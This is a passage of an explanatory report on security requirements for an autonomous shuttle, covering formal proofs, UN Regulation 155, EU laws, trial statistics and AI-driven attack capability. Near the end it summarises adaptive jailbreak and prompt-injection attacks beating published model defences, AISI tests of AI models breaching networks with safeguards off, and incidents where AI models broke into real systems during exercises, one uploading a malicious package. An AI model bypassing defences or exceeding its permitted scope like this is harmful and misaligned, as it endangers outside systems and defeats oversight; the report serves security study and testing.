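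*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) uses proof to analyze attacks on a vehicle's sensors. It models the vehicle as a program in which each sensor reading equals the true value, then makes an attacked copy in which the chosen sensor may report anything. In one example, it proves that a false reading from a car's cabin thermometer can't affect the car's speed. In another, a car has to brake before an obstacle. An attacker can make the car crash if it has only one speed sensor, but if it has three and takes a vote, an attack on any one of them makes no difference.

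A verification tool that handles only single runs can compare an attacked program with an unattacked one if the two copies are joined into a single program. The tool then has to prove that the important values in both copies match at the end of every control cycle.

Xiang and colleagues also define robust safety, which means that if the system is safe without the attack, it is safe with it. This separates the effect of the attack from the much harder question of whether the vehicle is safe at all. However, a vehicle that is unsafe without the attack meets the definition automatically, again because the assumption is false. A buyer should therefore also ask for evidence that the vehicle is safe when it is not under attack.

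### From English to logic

Few people who know what a shuttle should do can also write these formulas. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English with a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. For the shuttle, a requirement might read "in passenger_service mode when sources_differ Shuttle shall within 2.2 seconds satisfy alarm". FRET translates this into temporal logic and draws a diagram of what it means.

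*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports four projects. In the first, an aerospace company supplied 14 requirements and 20 test cases for an aircraft engine controller. After the team had discussed the requirements with the company and written them in FRET, there were 42. The company's engineers said FRET was useful "because it forces you to think about the actual meaning", according to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021). In another project, a robot arm had to grasp a spent rocket stage. The team built monitors from the FRET requirements and ran them in simulation and on the real arm, where they revealed errors in the requirements.

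FRET has limits that matter for security. It cannot express "any one of the sensors", so an engineer has to write the shuttle's clause once for each source or rely on a naming convention. If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so the shuttle can stop after any delay and still satisfy "Shuttle shall satisfy stopped". Farrell and colleagues also had trouble attaching the requirements to the company's model of the engine because the model was so large.

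Language models can translate ordinary English directly into linear temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements five times. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% to 83% across the models. Newer models have since replaced them.

One requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions, had a success rate of only 17%. Many of the formulas meant "if neither condition applies, the override is permitted". When one of the conditions does apply, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the system permits the override. This error is serious in a security clause because the formula looks right but doesn't prohibit the override.

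Ye and Yin got better results by translating each formula back into English and asking the user whether it matched what they meant. For example, a user wanted a blind to stay closed for five minutes, but the model used "eventually" instead of "always". The user noticed the mistake when the English version said the blind would be closed at some point. On 500 requirements, the two most accurate models got about 89% right at the first attempt. With feedback, the four strongest reached 98.0% to 99.2%, although another language model played the user in most of these tests.

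Experts then checked 634 accepted formulas and found five wrong, an error rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, if errors are independent, a set of 100 formulas has about a 55% chance of containing at least one wrong formula, and an attacker may need only one. An engineer should therefore read every formula in a security clause and try it on a few runs that it ought to reject.

### What logic leaves out

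Formalising every clause would cost too much. Newcomb and Ochoa note that organisations often skip formal analysis or keep it for the few requirements that justify the expense. Computing time is also a problem, because Tabuada and Neider's bound for building a controller automatically from a formula is doubly exponential. If a formula with n parts took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, three parts would take 256 steps and five would take over four billion. The shuttle's engineers would do best to start with the clauses on position and software, where the quantities are measurable and a small mistake can put the shuttle in the wrong lane.

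Logic also can't supply an assumption that nobody has thought of. The engineers noticed the missing drift limit when translating the position clause because they already knew about it and could see that the formula allowed too much. A proof that assumes two sensors are independent remains logically valid even if one piece of tape can cover both.

Some words cannot be translated into a formula. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left but not to "cut in". An engineer could replace this with a fixed minimum gap in metres, but the gap a good driver leaves depends on speed, weather and what the other driver is doing. The Code also tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, and formalising this rule requires assumptions about how other drivers behave.

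"Pedestrian" is even harder to formalize. STL needs a function that turns signals into a number, and nobody can write one that takes a camera image's pixels and returns a positive number exactly when the image shows a person. The closest substitute is a learned model, which an attacker can fool. If the engineers write "whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the shuttle brakes within 0.8 seconds", a shuttle whose detector never reports anyone satisfies the formula.

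On a test track, the engineers can avoid the problem by measuring where the people are and using those positions in the formula. On the road, their existing rule is to brake for anything solid that the lidar measures in the lane. This rule needs only distances, but it will also make the shuttle brake for an empty cardboard box.

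## Security clauses in regulations and standards

A buyer could put the shuttle's clauses so far in a contract. The shuttle also has to comply with the law before it can carry passengers on a public road. Like the engineers, legislators have to choose which attacker to assume, what the system must preserve and what evidence to accept. But their clauses have to fit thousands of designs, so most leave out specific numbers.

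### UN Regulation No. 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main international security rule for road vehicles. It covers cars, buses, lorries and trailers that have at least one electronic control unit. In countries that apply it, an approval authority must refuse to approve any vehicle type that doesn't meet it.

The regulation imposes one set of duties on the manufacturer's organisation. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cyber security management system, meaning the processes it uses to find, assess and deal with risks. These processes must cover development, production and the period until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. They include monitoring for attacks on vehicles in use and dealing with new flaws "within a reasonable timeframe", whereas the shuttle's software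 clause allows 14 days.

The manufacturer also has duties concerning the vehicle itself. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle's parts, their interactions and any external systems, covering every threat listed in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". Under paragraph 7.3.4, the manufacturer must then protect the vehicle against the risks identified, using proportionate mitigations. These must include any relevant mitigations listed in Annex 5. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another.

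These paragraphs do not specify how capable an attacker the system must withstand. The manufacturer chooses which attacker to assume when it assesses the risk. In the shuttle's analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, changing that assumption raised the risk of satellite spoofing from 2 to 5. A manufacturer that assumes a weaker attacker can therefore justify less protection as proportionate.

The same choice affects the evidence. The authority must test a vehicle, but only to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. It tests a sample of these measures, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high, so a low rating also makes a test less likely. The manufacturer itself tests whether the measures work, and this testing must be "appropriate and sufficient". The authority must refuse approval if it is not, but the regulation doesn't require anyone independent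 to try to make the shuttle leave its lane.

### The threats and mitigations of Annex 5

Annex 5 gives each threat a number and pairs it with one or more mitigations, whose numbers begin with M. The table matches some of the attacks on the shuttle with the nearest entries.

| Attack on the shuttle | Nearest threat in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite messages | 4.1, spoofing of messages by impersonation | M10, verify messages |
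| One car posing as several | 4.2, Sybil attack | M11, store cryptographic keys securely |
| False commands on the internal network | 11.1, malicious internal messages | M15, consider measures to detect them |
| Laser aimed at the lidar | 16.3, interference with wireless systems or sensors | M20, protect systems that have remote access |
| Tape over the lidar | 32.1, physical manipulation | M9, prevent and detect unauthorised access |
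| Backdoor from poisoned training data | 27.1, hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | M23, follow best practice |
| Sticker on a stop sign | None | None |

M10 is the clearest of these: "The vehicle shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". A tester can send a forged order and see whether the shuttle obeys it. The wording suits orders from a control centre, where the content of the message is what matters, but it suits satellite navigation less well, because a receiver that checks Galileo's signatures could satisfy M10 and still follow genuine signals that an attacker has delayed.

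Threat 16.3 reads "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". It isn't clear whether "short range wireless" also describes the sensors, in which case the entry may not cover lidar. Under either reading, its mitigation, M20, is a poor match. M20 requires security controls on systems that have remote access, which suits the other threats in the group, such as misuse of a remote key, but a lidar takes in light from anyone who points a laser at it. A manufacturer could protect every remote login on the vehicle and record 16.3 as dealt with without making the lidar any harder to attack.

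Threat 32.1 comes closer, because one of its examples is an attack on the physical signal, using a magnet to mislead a sensor connected to the gearbox. However, M9 concerns unauthorised access, which a passenger doesn't gain by sticking tape over a lidar at a bus stop. The table that pairs the threat with M9 leaves out the magnet and mentions only unauthorised hardware.

The most useful mitigation for sensors is M7's suggestion of "correlating the data from different sources of information", as the shuttle does with its three position sources. However, UNECE offers this advice for a different threat, the falsification of vehicle records such as mileage, and says only that it "could" help.

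No entry mentions altered signs, road markings or images. The definitions make this gap harder to close because they describe cyber security as protection from threats "to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the shuttle. An authority could answer that paragraph 7.3.3 covers any other relevant risk. That seems the better reading for a vehicle with no driver to notice the sign, but the manufacturer could reasonably argue that altered signs fall outside the paragraph.

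Written instructions cause a similar difficulty. Threat 6.1, "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", fits the board that reads "Speed limit 80" fairly well. Its mitigation is again M10, but the shuttle can't authenticate a cardboard sign. The engineers instead limited what any text can make the shuttle do, a measure the annex doesn't suggest.

The list is still useful because it prompts a manufacturer to consider dishonest staff, stolen update keys, debugging ports that developers forgot to close, and encryption that is "soon to be deprecated". Paragraph 7.3.4 also requires a manufacturer who notices a poor match between a threat and its listed mitigation to address it. But manufacturers may not notice, because each threat already has a mitigation beside it.

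### The dispute over satellite messages

Threat 4.1 gives satellite navigation messages as an example of messages an attacker may forge. This led to a dispute about whether an example in a regulation can become a requirement.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), an entry in a database of vehicle regulation documents, records that in July 2022 the engineering standards body SAE International asked what the regulation's annex required about authenticating satellite messages. In September the UN working party on automated vehicles passed the question to its specialist group on cyber security.

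SAE was not satisfied with that group's review and returned to the working party in January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), SAE's expert accepted that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence against satellite spoofing, but thought the annex shouldn't list the example until manufacturers were using the technology widely in production. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union confirmed that nobody had deployed it yet.

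The United Kingdom's expert replied that there had been a misunderstanding, since the regulation didn't mandate any technology. The American expert recalled the objections that the listed method was unavailable, that the annex mentioned no alternatives and that other technology could work equally well. SAE's expert then conceded that the regulation didn't legally require the method, but explained that the example could become a requirement in practice and already had for one Tier 2 supplier (a company that supplies a carmaker's own suppliers).

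An amendment followed, but it was not the one SAE had drafted. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) says Supplement 2 improves the explanations and examples for spoofing threats, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* dates it to 5 January 2024. The older wording used messages between vehicles driving in a platoon as an example, while the current text refers to messages by which vehicles announce their presence or coordinate manoeuvres. It still names satellite messages and pairs them with M10.

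The United Kingdom was right that the regulation allows alternative mitigations, but they have become harder to justify. Paragraph 7.3.4 expressly lets a manufacturer replace a mitigation that is "technically not feasible", but for cars, buses and lorries this applies only to types first approved before 1 July 2024. For a newer type, the manufacturer has to argue that M10 is irrelevant or insufficient.

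SAE's complaint about availability is much weaker since Galileo's authentication service began in July 2025, but its complaint about suppliers still applies. A purchasing department that has to show compliance will find it easier to copy "verify satellite messages" into a contract than to assess whether wheel sensors combined with road magnets would work better. A clause about the error in the computed position would have let the supplier choose the method.

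### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 governments adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation, both for self-driving vehicles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that their content is identical but they belong to separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. The global regulation falls under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country has to put the global regulation into its own law.

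Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 parties (at least 13) object by then.

Judging by the available accounts, the new rules add little to the security duties in Regulation No. 155. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security testing, describes cyber security under the rules as a responsibility for the vehicle's whole life, consistent with Regulation No. 155 and its companion on software updates. The American notice lists the draft's main contents, including a safety management system, testing, a safety case and monitoring after sale, without mentioning cyber security.

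The safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, has to cover the vehicle's driving as a whole. An authority could therefore still ask for evidence about altered signs there, even if the manufacturer had argued that they were outside Regulation No. 155, but it would have to think to ask. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

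Some of the accompanying guidance could create new openings for an attacker. A British draft of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from "road safety agents", such as an order to pull over or avoid a road. These instructions may arrive as lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs. Vehicles have to obey the police, but an attacker could imitate some of these signals, since anyone can buy a flashing light or paint a sign. The draft also allows remote intervention, and the shuttle's engineers use this option by having a person in the control centre handle such cases.

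### Remote operators

A driverless vehicle often has an operator who is neither its manufacturer nor its supplier. In September 2025 the United Kingdom identified this as a gap in Regulation No. 155, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025). In an April 2026 presentation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), it explained that the regulation makes manufacturers manage the risks from their suppliers, but an operator is a customer. If somebody hacks the operator, the vehicle may receive unauthorised requests from a genuine source. The new rules on automated driving also let operators end automated driving remotely.

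The United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers identify the risks that operators pose and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. It drafted additions to the tables in Annex 5 of Regulation No. 155 to require this. The regulation already covers part of the problem, since the risk assessment must include external systems and the annex lists dishonest staff and disrupted servers as threats, but it places no duty on the operator.

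Informing operators gives limited protection, because a well-advised operator can still lose control of a workstation, and one workstation may command a whole fleet. The shuttle's communication clause has a similar weakness, because it treats theft of the control centre's keys as a residual risk. The shuttle's engineers could reduce that risk by also limiting what genuine orders can do. For example, they could extend the ban on stopping inside a junction, which applies to messages from roadside units and other vehicles, to remote orders to end automated driving. An attacker who took over the control centre could then halt the service but couldn't leave forty shuttles stopped inside junctions.

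The proposal has made slow progress. The June minutes on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) record that it needed further development. In September the group didn't discuss it, but invited members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5. The next amendment to the regulation only clarifies the regulation's scope. It is expected to go to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*.

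Reporting rules may leave a related gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal on which security problems manufacturers must report under the automated driving rules. The proposal would widen one entry from control units compromised by an attacker to any identified threat to a safety-relevant unit, and would delete the entry for manipulation of the system's control channel. The deletion is hard to understand, because a false order from a hacked operator may arrive even if no control unit on the vehicle is at fault.

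### Aircraft, machines, software and weapons

Other fields have written security clauses with quite different attackers in mind. The table lists five such clauses, from a European certification rule for large aeroplanes, three European Union laws and a US Department of Defense directive.

| Clause | What it covers | Operative words | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1319 | Large aeroplanes | Protection from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" | In use since January 2021 |
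| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | Machines, including many robots | Withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter them | August 2026 for most systems in the original text |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Products with software or network connections | No "known exploitable vulnerabilities" at sale | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
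| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" | Current wording from January 2023 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 15 should check which date now applies. The three EU laws largely leave approved road vehicles to vehicle law, so they matter more for a warehouse robot than for the shuttle, but the shuttle's engineers can still borrow from them.

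The aviation clause protects the safety of the aeroplane, so it doesn't cover attacks that only leak passengers' data. It is also limited to "electronic" interactions, which under aviation standards generally include malicious software and forged data but not physical attacks such as jamming. Designers have to deal with a jammed satellite signal under other rules, as a loss of navigation. This works if jamming has the same effects as an ordinary failure, but an attacker can choose to start jamming at the worst moment.

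Of the language in the European clauses, the Machinery Regulation's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" comes closest to an attacker bound. Its advantage is that what counts as foreseeable can change with the evidence. Few people would have foreseen tape as an attack on a lidar ten years ago, but a manufacturer can hardly call it unforeseeable after researchers presented it at a conference in August 2026. The disadvantage is that a designer can't tell beforehand which attacks a court would consider foreseeable.

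Section 1.1.9 of the same annex is easier to test. It requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. The Unitree robots that strangers could take over by Bluetooth would probably not meet this requirement. The section also requires that safety-critical software and data be protected against accidental or intentional corruption, and that any interference with the software be recorded. It treats accidents and attacks together, which is appropriate when a fault causes the same harm either way.

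Article 15 of the AI Act is the only one of the five clauses that clearly covers an attack such as putting a sticker on a road sign. It lists data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, and inputs designed to make a model err. But it requires measures against these attacks only "where appropriate" and doesn't specify how well they must work. A manufacturer could train its network on a few thousand images of altered signs, document the training, and reasonably claim to have complied, even if a new pattern still made the network misread a sign.

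Two of these laws refer to "third parties", a term that is also narrower than the shuttle's threat model. A contractor's employee who mislabels training images might not count as a third party, although data poisoning is on the AI Act's list. A contract clause can avoid the question by describing what the attacker can do, as the clause on the data attacker does.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the state of the product's parts rather than its behaviour. A robot could go on sale with no known exploitable flaw and still be easy to mislead with a mirror, if nobody regarded that as a flaw. The Act is stronger on what happens after the sale. A manufacturer must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. This deadline is more specific than the "reasonable timeframe" in Regulation No. 155.

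Directive 3000.09 gives the most detail about how the attacker behaves. It requires realistic testing to ensure that weapon systems function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. An adaptive adversary studies the defence and changes the attack, so testing against a fixed list of attacks, however long, doesn't produce the evidence that the directive requires. The shuttle's trials follow the same principle by using testers who know the design. However, the directive doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and whether it functions "as anticipated" depends on what people expected of it.

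### Duties on process and duties on outcome

Most of these clauses require the manufacturer to identify and address risks, and fewer specify what the machine must do under attack. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, criticised this approach in its comments on the draft global regulation, arguing that regulating a process "does not establish a safety performance floor". The result depends on the judgement of the people involved, even when a third party reviews their work. The Alliance still supported adopting the regulation.

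The argument applies with some force to Regulation No. 155. Two manufacturers can follow the same process, assume different attackers and sell vehicles that differ greatly in how easily somebody can steer them off the road. A buyer can't tell from the approval mark which vehicle is harder to attack. The European Commission raised a related concern in expert discussions of the regulation in 2019. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its view was that pass or fail criteria matter when countries have to recognise each other's approvals, because a lenient authority would otherwise set the standard for everyone.

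Under the regulation, each authority proposes its own minimum performance levels. Before it first grants an approval, it has to upload these levels and its methods to a secure database, and other authorities have 14 days to comment. If the authorities can't settle a disagreement, the UN working party agrees on a common interpretation.

Authorities also disagree about who should judge the process. A manufacturer can get its management certificate from one authority and its vehicle approval from another. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed requiring the same authority to issue both, so that one body would have a complete view (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Industry associations objected to the extra administration, and the specialist group had not reached consensus by September.

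Outcome clauses also have problems, as the Alliance's comments show. The draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objected that no driving system could guarantee this, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the distance a vehicle needs to stop. It also objected to the standard of a "competent and careful human driver", because there is no agreed way to measure it. Both objections are stronger when an attacker is involved. A vehicle can't avoid every collision if an attacker controls its brakes, and comparison with a careful human driver doesn't help specify how a lidar should respond to a laser.

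A fixed outcome test would be measurable, but it would go out of date, and manufacturers could design for it, as they could have done with the four spoofing scenarios that researchers once proposed for drones. A process duty lasts as long as the vehicles do. Under Regulation No. 155, the manufacturer has to report at least once a year that its mitigations still work. This depends on the manufacturer staying in business, a problem that an outcome test would not solve either. In May 2026 Germany asked the working party what happens to such duties when a manufacturer stops operating.

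Legislators sometimes combine outcome and process requirements in a way that loses the benefit of both. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that attacks do not impair the system, but sets no limit on the attacker. The manufacturer then demonstrates this by complying with Regulation No. 155, which is mostly a process. CS 25.1319 similarly requires that the aeroplane be protected, and the applicant proves this by showing that it has identified, assessed and mitigated the risks as necessary.

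A better combination would use the process to set the bound and a test to check the outcome. An entry for sensors in a refreshed Annex 5 might read:

> The manufacturer shall state how many of the sensors used for steering and braking an attacker can falsify, jam or cover at once without making the vehicle leave its lane or hit a person. The number shall be at least one. The manufacturer shall also state which changes to signs, road markings and other objects the vehicle can withstand. The approval authority shall test both statements on a track, using attacks it has not disclosed to the manufacturer.

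This leaves the design open, so it wouldn't repeat the dispute over satellite messages. It also gives buyers a number to compare and sets a minimum that no risk rating can lower. The minimum would be controversial because a vehicle that relies on a single forward camera would fail as soon as somebody covered the lens, unless it could stop safely without the camera.

The tests would also need skilled people. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess automated driving across complex situations, and few approval authorities employ anyone with experience of spoofing satellite receivers. The authorities could share the work, since they already have a secure database for exchanging their methods.

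## Testing whether a clause is met and keeping it current

Most of the shuttle's clauses require 300 trials in which the attack never succeeds. If the trials are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of failing in all 300, so engineers who see no successes can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

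However, this figure is an average over the attacks the testers happened to use, while the clause covers every attacker within its bound. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to vary the speed and timing of a false satellite signal, and only one pushes the shuttle out of its lane, but does so every time. Testers who choose a variation at random for each of 300 trials have a 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74% chance of never trying that one. They would correctly report an average success rate below 1%, but an attacker who had found the one variation would succeed on every journey.

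The trials may not be independent, either. If the testers run all 300 in one dry week on one shuttle, every trial has the same weather, tyres and sensors. A manufacturer can also keep repeating the series until the design passes. A design that fails 1% of trials has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 series. The manufacturer should therefore report every series it starts, and restart the count from zero after a failure.

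### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content that the model's developer has forbidden. The defences' developers had typically tested them against a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general-purpose search program that took no account of the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

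Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. They repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them and revised the best ones. They did this in four ways: calculating changes from the model's internal values, training another model to write attacks, searching through variations, and running an online competition with more than 500 people. The table shows how often the adapted attacks succeeded.

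| Type of defence | Results of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

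Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MELON depends partly on secrecy, but the automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence. In a subset of cases that both the search and human competitors tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors together succeeded in all of them.

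These experiments favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and often saw a score after each attempt. An attacker beside the road gets less feedback. But the shuttle's clauses allow unlimited preparation, so it is right to test them under conditions that favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that a tester can at most try hard to break it and fail.

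Fixed tests can mislead in vehicles too. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) reports a simulation of a lane-keeping system in which standard test attacks, such as replaying old messages, produced alarm rates of 66% to 100%. The researchers then used recordings of normal traffic to build a false lane position that changed plausibly. None of the seven monitors exceeded a 2.4% alarm rate, although the vehicle ended up 1.25 m off course and was outside its lane for more than nine seconds. The simulation covered a single manoeuvre on a network without message authentication. The shuttle signs its messages, which should block this attack. Even so, catching all the standard attacks is very little evidence that a supplier's detector can handle new ones.

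Adaptive testing needs far more attempts than a track allows. One attack program that Nasr and colleagues describe makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to improve one short phrase. The shuttle's testers can search for attacks in simulation, then repeat each of the strongest ones 300 times on the track. The 1% limit then applies to the strongest attacks they could find, which is much more useful than applying it to an average. The manufacturer shouldn't see these attacks beforehand.

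### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers a whole clause.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The software meets its specification for every input that the proof covers | The assumptions are true on the road |
| Simulation | How the shuttle responds to a very large number of attacks | Effects missing from the simulator, such as reflections from a wet road |
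| Penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break in | A particular way in exists | No other way in exists |
| Track test | How the real shuttle moves under a chosen attack | How it responds to attacks that nobody chose |
| Field monitoring | Which assumptions fail in service | Attacks that set off no alarm or haven't happened yet |

A manufacturer can't run every test against every threat. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) sends only threats rated above a set risk level to penetration testing. This saves effort, but a threat that an analyst wrongly rates as low never gets the test that might have exposed the mistake. Breier and Hou propose a useful safeguard for hardware attacks, giving a part no credit for resistance until the required evidence exists.

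They also examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation. The shuttle's testers should probably try the service ports before anything elaborate.

A period without attacks in service is weak evidence that a clause is met, because attackers may not have started. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

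### An assurance case for the position clause

A security assurance case arranges the evidence as an argument, so that a critic can challenge each step. This short example, with illustrative figures, covers the part of the position clause that applies when all three sources are working.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No part of the shuttle leaves its lane when the roadside attacker falsifies any one position source |
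| Argument | (1) The other two sources stay accurate to 0.1 m. (2) The middle of the three values is then accurate to 0.1 m. (3) The steering keeps the computed position within 0.2 m of the middle of the lane. (4) The shuttle is therefore at most 0.3 m off centre, and the lane allows 0.5 m |
| Evidence | For step 1, measurements along the whole route and trials with each of the attacker's devices. For step 2, a proof. For step 3, track measurements. For the claim as a whole, 300 trials of each of the strongest attacks |
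| Attempted rebuttal | The lidar software starts its map search near the satellite position, so one false signal could corrupt two sources |

The engineers have to answer the rebuttal to step 1. They might start the lidar search from the wheel position instead, but then a false wheel reading could corrupt two sources. A better answer is to make the lidar software search the full width of the road, whatever positions the other sources give. The testers then falsify the satellite and wheel positions in turn and check that the lidar position stays accurate to 0.1 m.

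People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so a separate team should look for rebuttals and be free to question the bound as well as the argument. In this example, the team would point out that an attacker with both a transmitter and a laser could falsify two sources, a possibility the engineers have recorded as a residual risk.

A named director of the operating company should accept that risk, because the operator decides whether the shuttle runs. The engineers shouldn't accept it on the operator's behalf, and the approval authority can still refuse to let the service open. Passengers and pedestrians would suffer most of the harm but don't sign the acceptance, so the operator has good reason to publish a summary of the risk it has accepted.

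Breier and Hou note that the written justification for a retained risk can be monitored. The director's signature should therefore come with an expiry date and a description of what would reopen the decision, such as a demonstration that someone can falsify a moving vehicle's satellite and lidar positions at the same time.

### How AI changes the ratings

Feasibility ratings depend on the time, skill and equipment an attack requires, among other things, and AI reduces the time and skill needed. In April 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours.

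AISI then built a network with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If AISI had tested only the older model, the network would have looked secure.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

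These tests involved computer networks, so they bear most directly on the shuttle's message and software clauses. An attacker who wants to spoof a satellite signal still has to buy a transmitter and stand near the road. But AI could help with studying the positioning software, which took up most of the first attacker's time in the earlier analysis. Suppose that it cuts the preparation from six months to one, and lets a proficient person do an expert's work. On the ISO/SAE 21434 example scale, the points for time fall from 17 to 4 and those for expertise from 6 to 3, so

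28 − 13 − 3 = 12

The feasibility rises from very low to high, and the risk from 2 to 5, without anyone publishing the attack. The knowledge rating can change in a similar way. The attack that ud din and Ahmed built from recorded traffic scored 13 points less than one that relied on confidential design data, and the lower score raised its feasibility from low to high.

The ratings also need frequent review. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 8 months. At that pace, the length grows about sixfold in a year. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, and the newest models in the analysis were already above it.

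Restricting access to the best models gives only brief protection. In July 2026, AISI estimated that models anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the leading ones in cyber ability. A rating that assumes only a few companies have a capability could therefore be wrong before an annual review, so the shuttle's engineers should review theirs at least every six months.

The clauses should go out of date more slowly than the ratings because they mostly limit what an attacker can reach, not how clever the attacker is. "One position source out of three" means the same whether a person or a program plans the attack. The evidence that a clause is met does need to change. Human testers attacked the HACMS aircraft for six weeks, which was a demanding test, but the shuttle's testers should also use the best AI systems an attacker could obtain.

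Testing with AI can harm systems outside the test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

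Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic's first search of its records also missed one of the four incidents.

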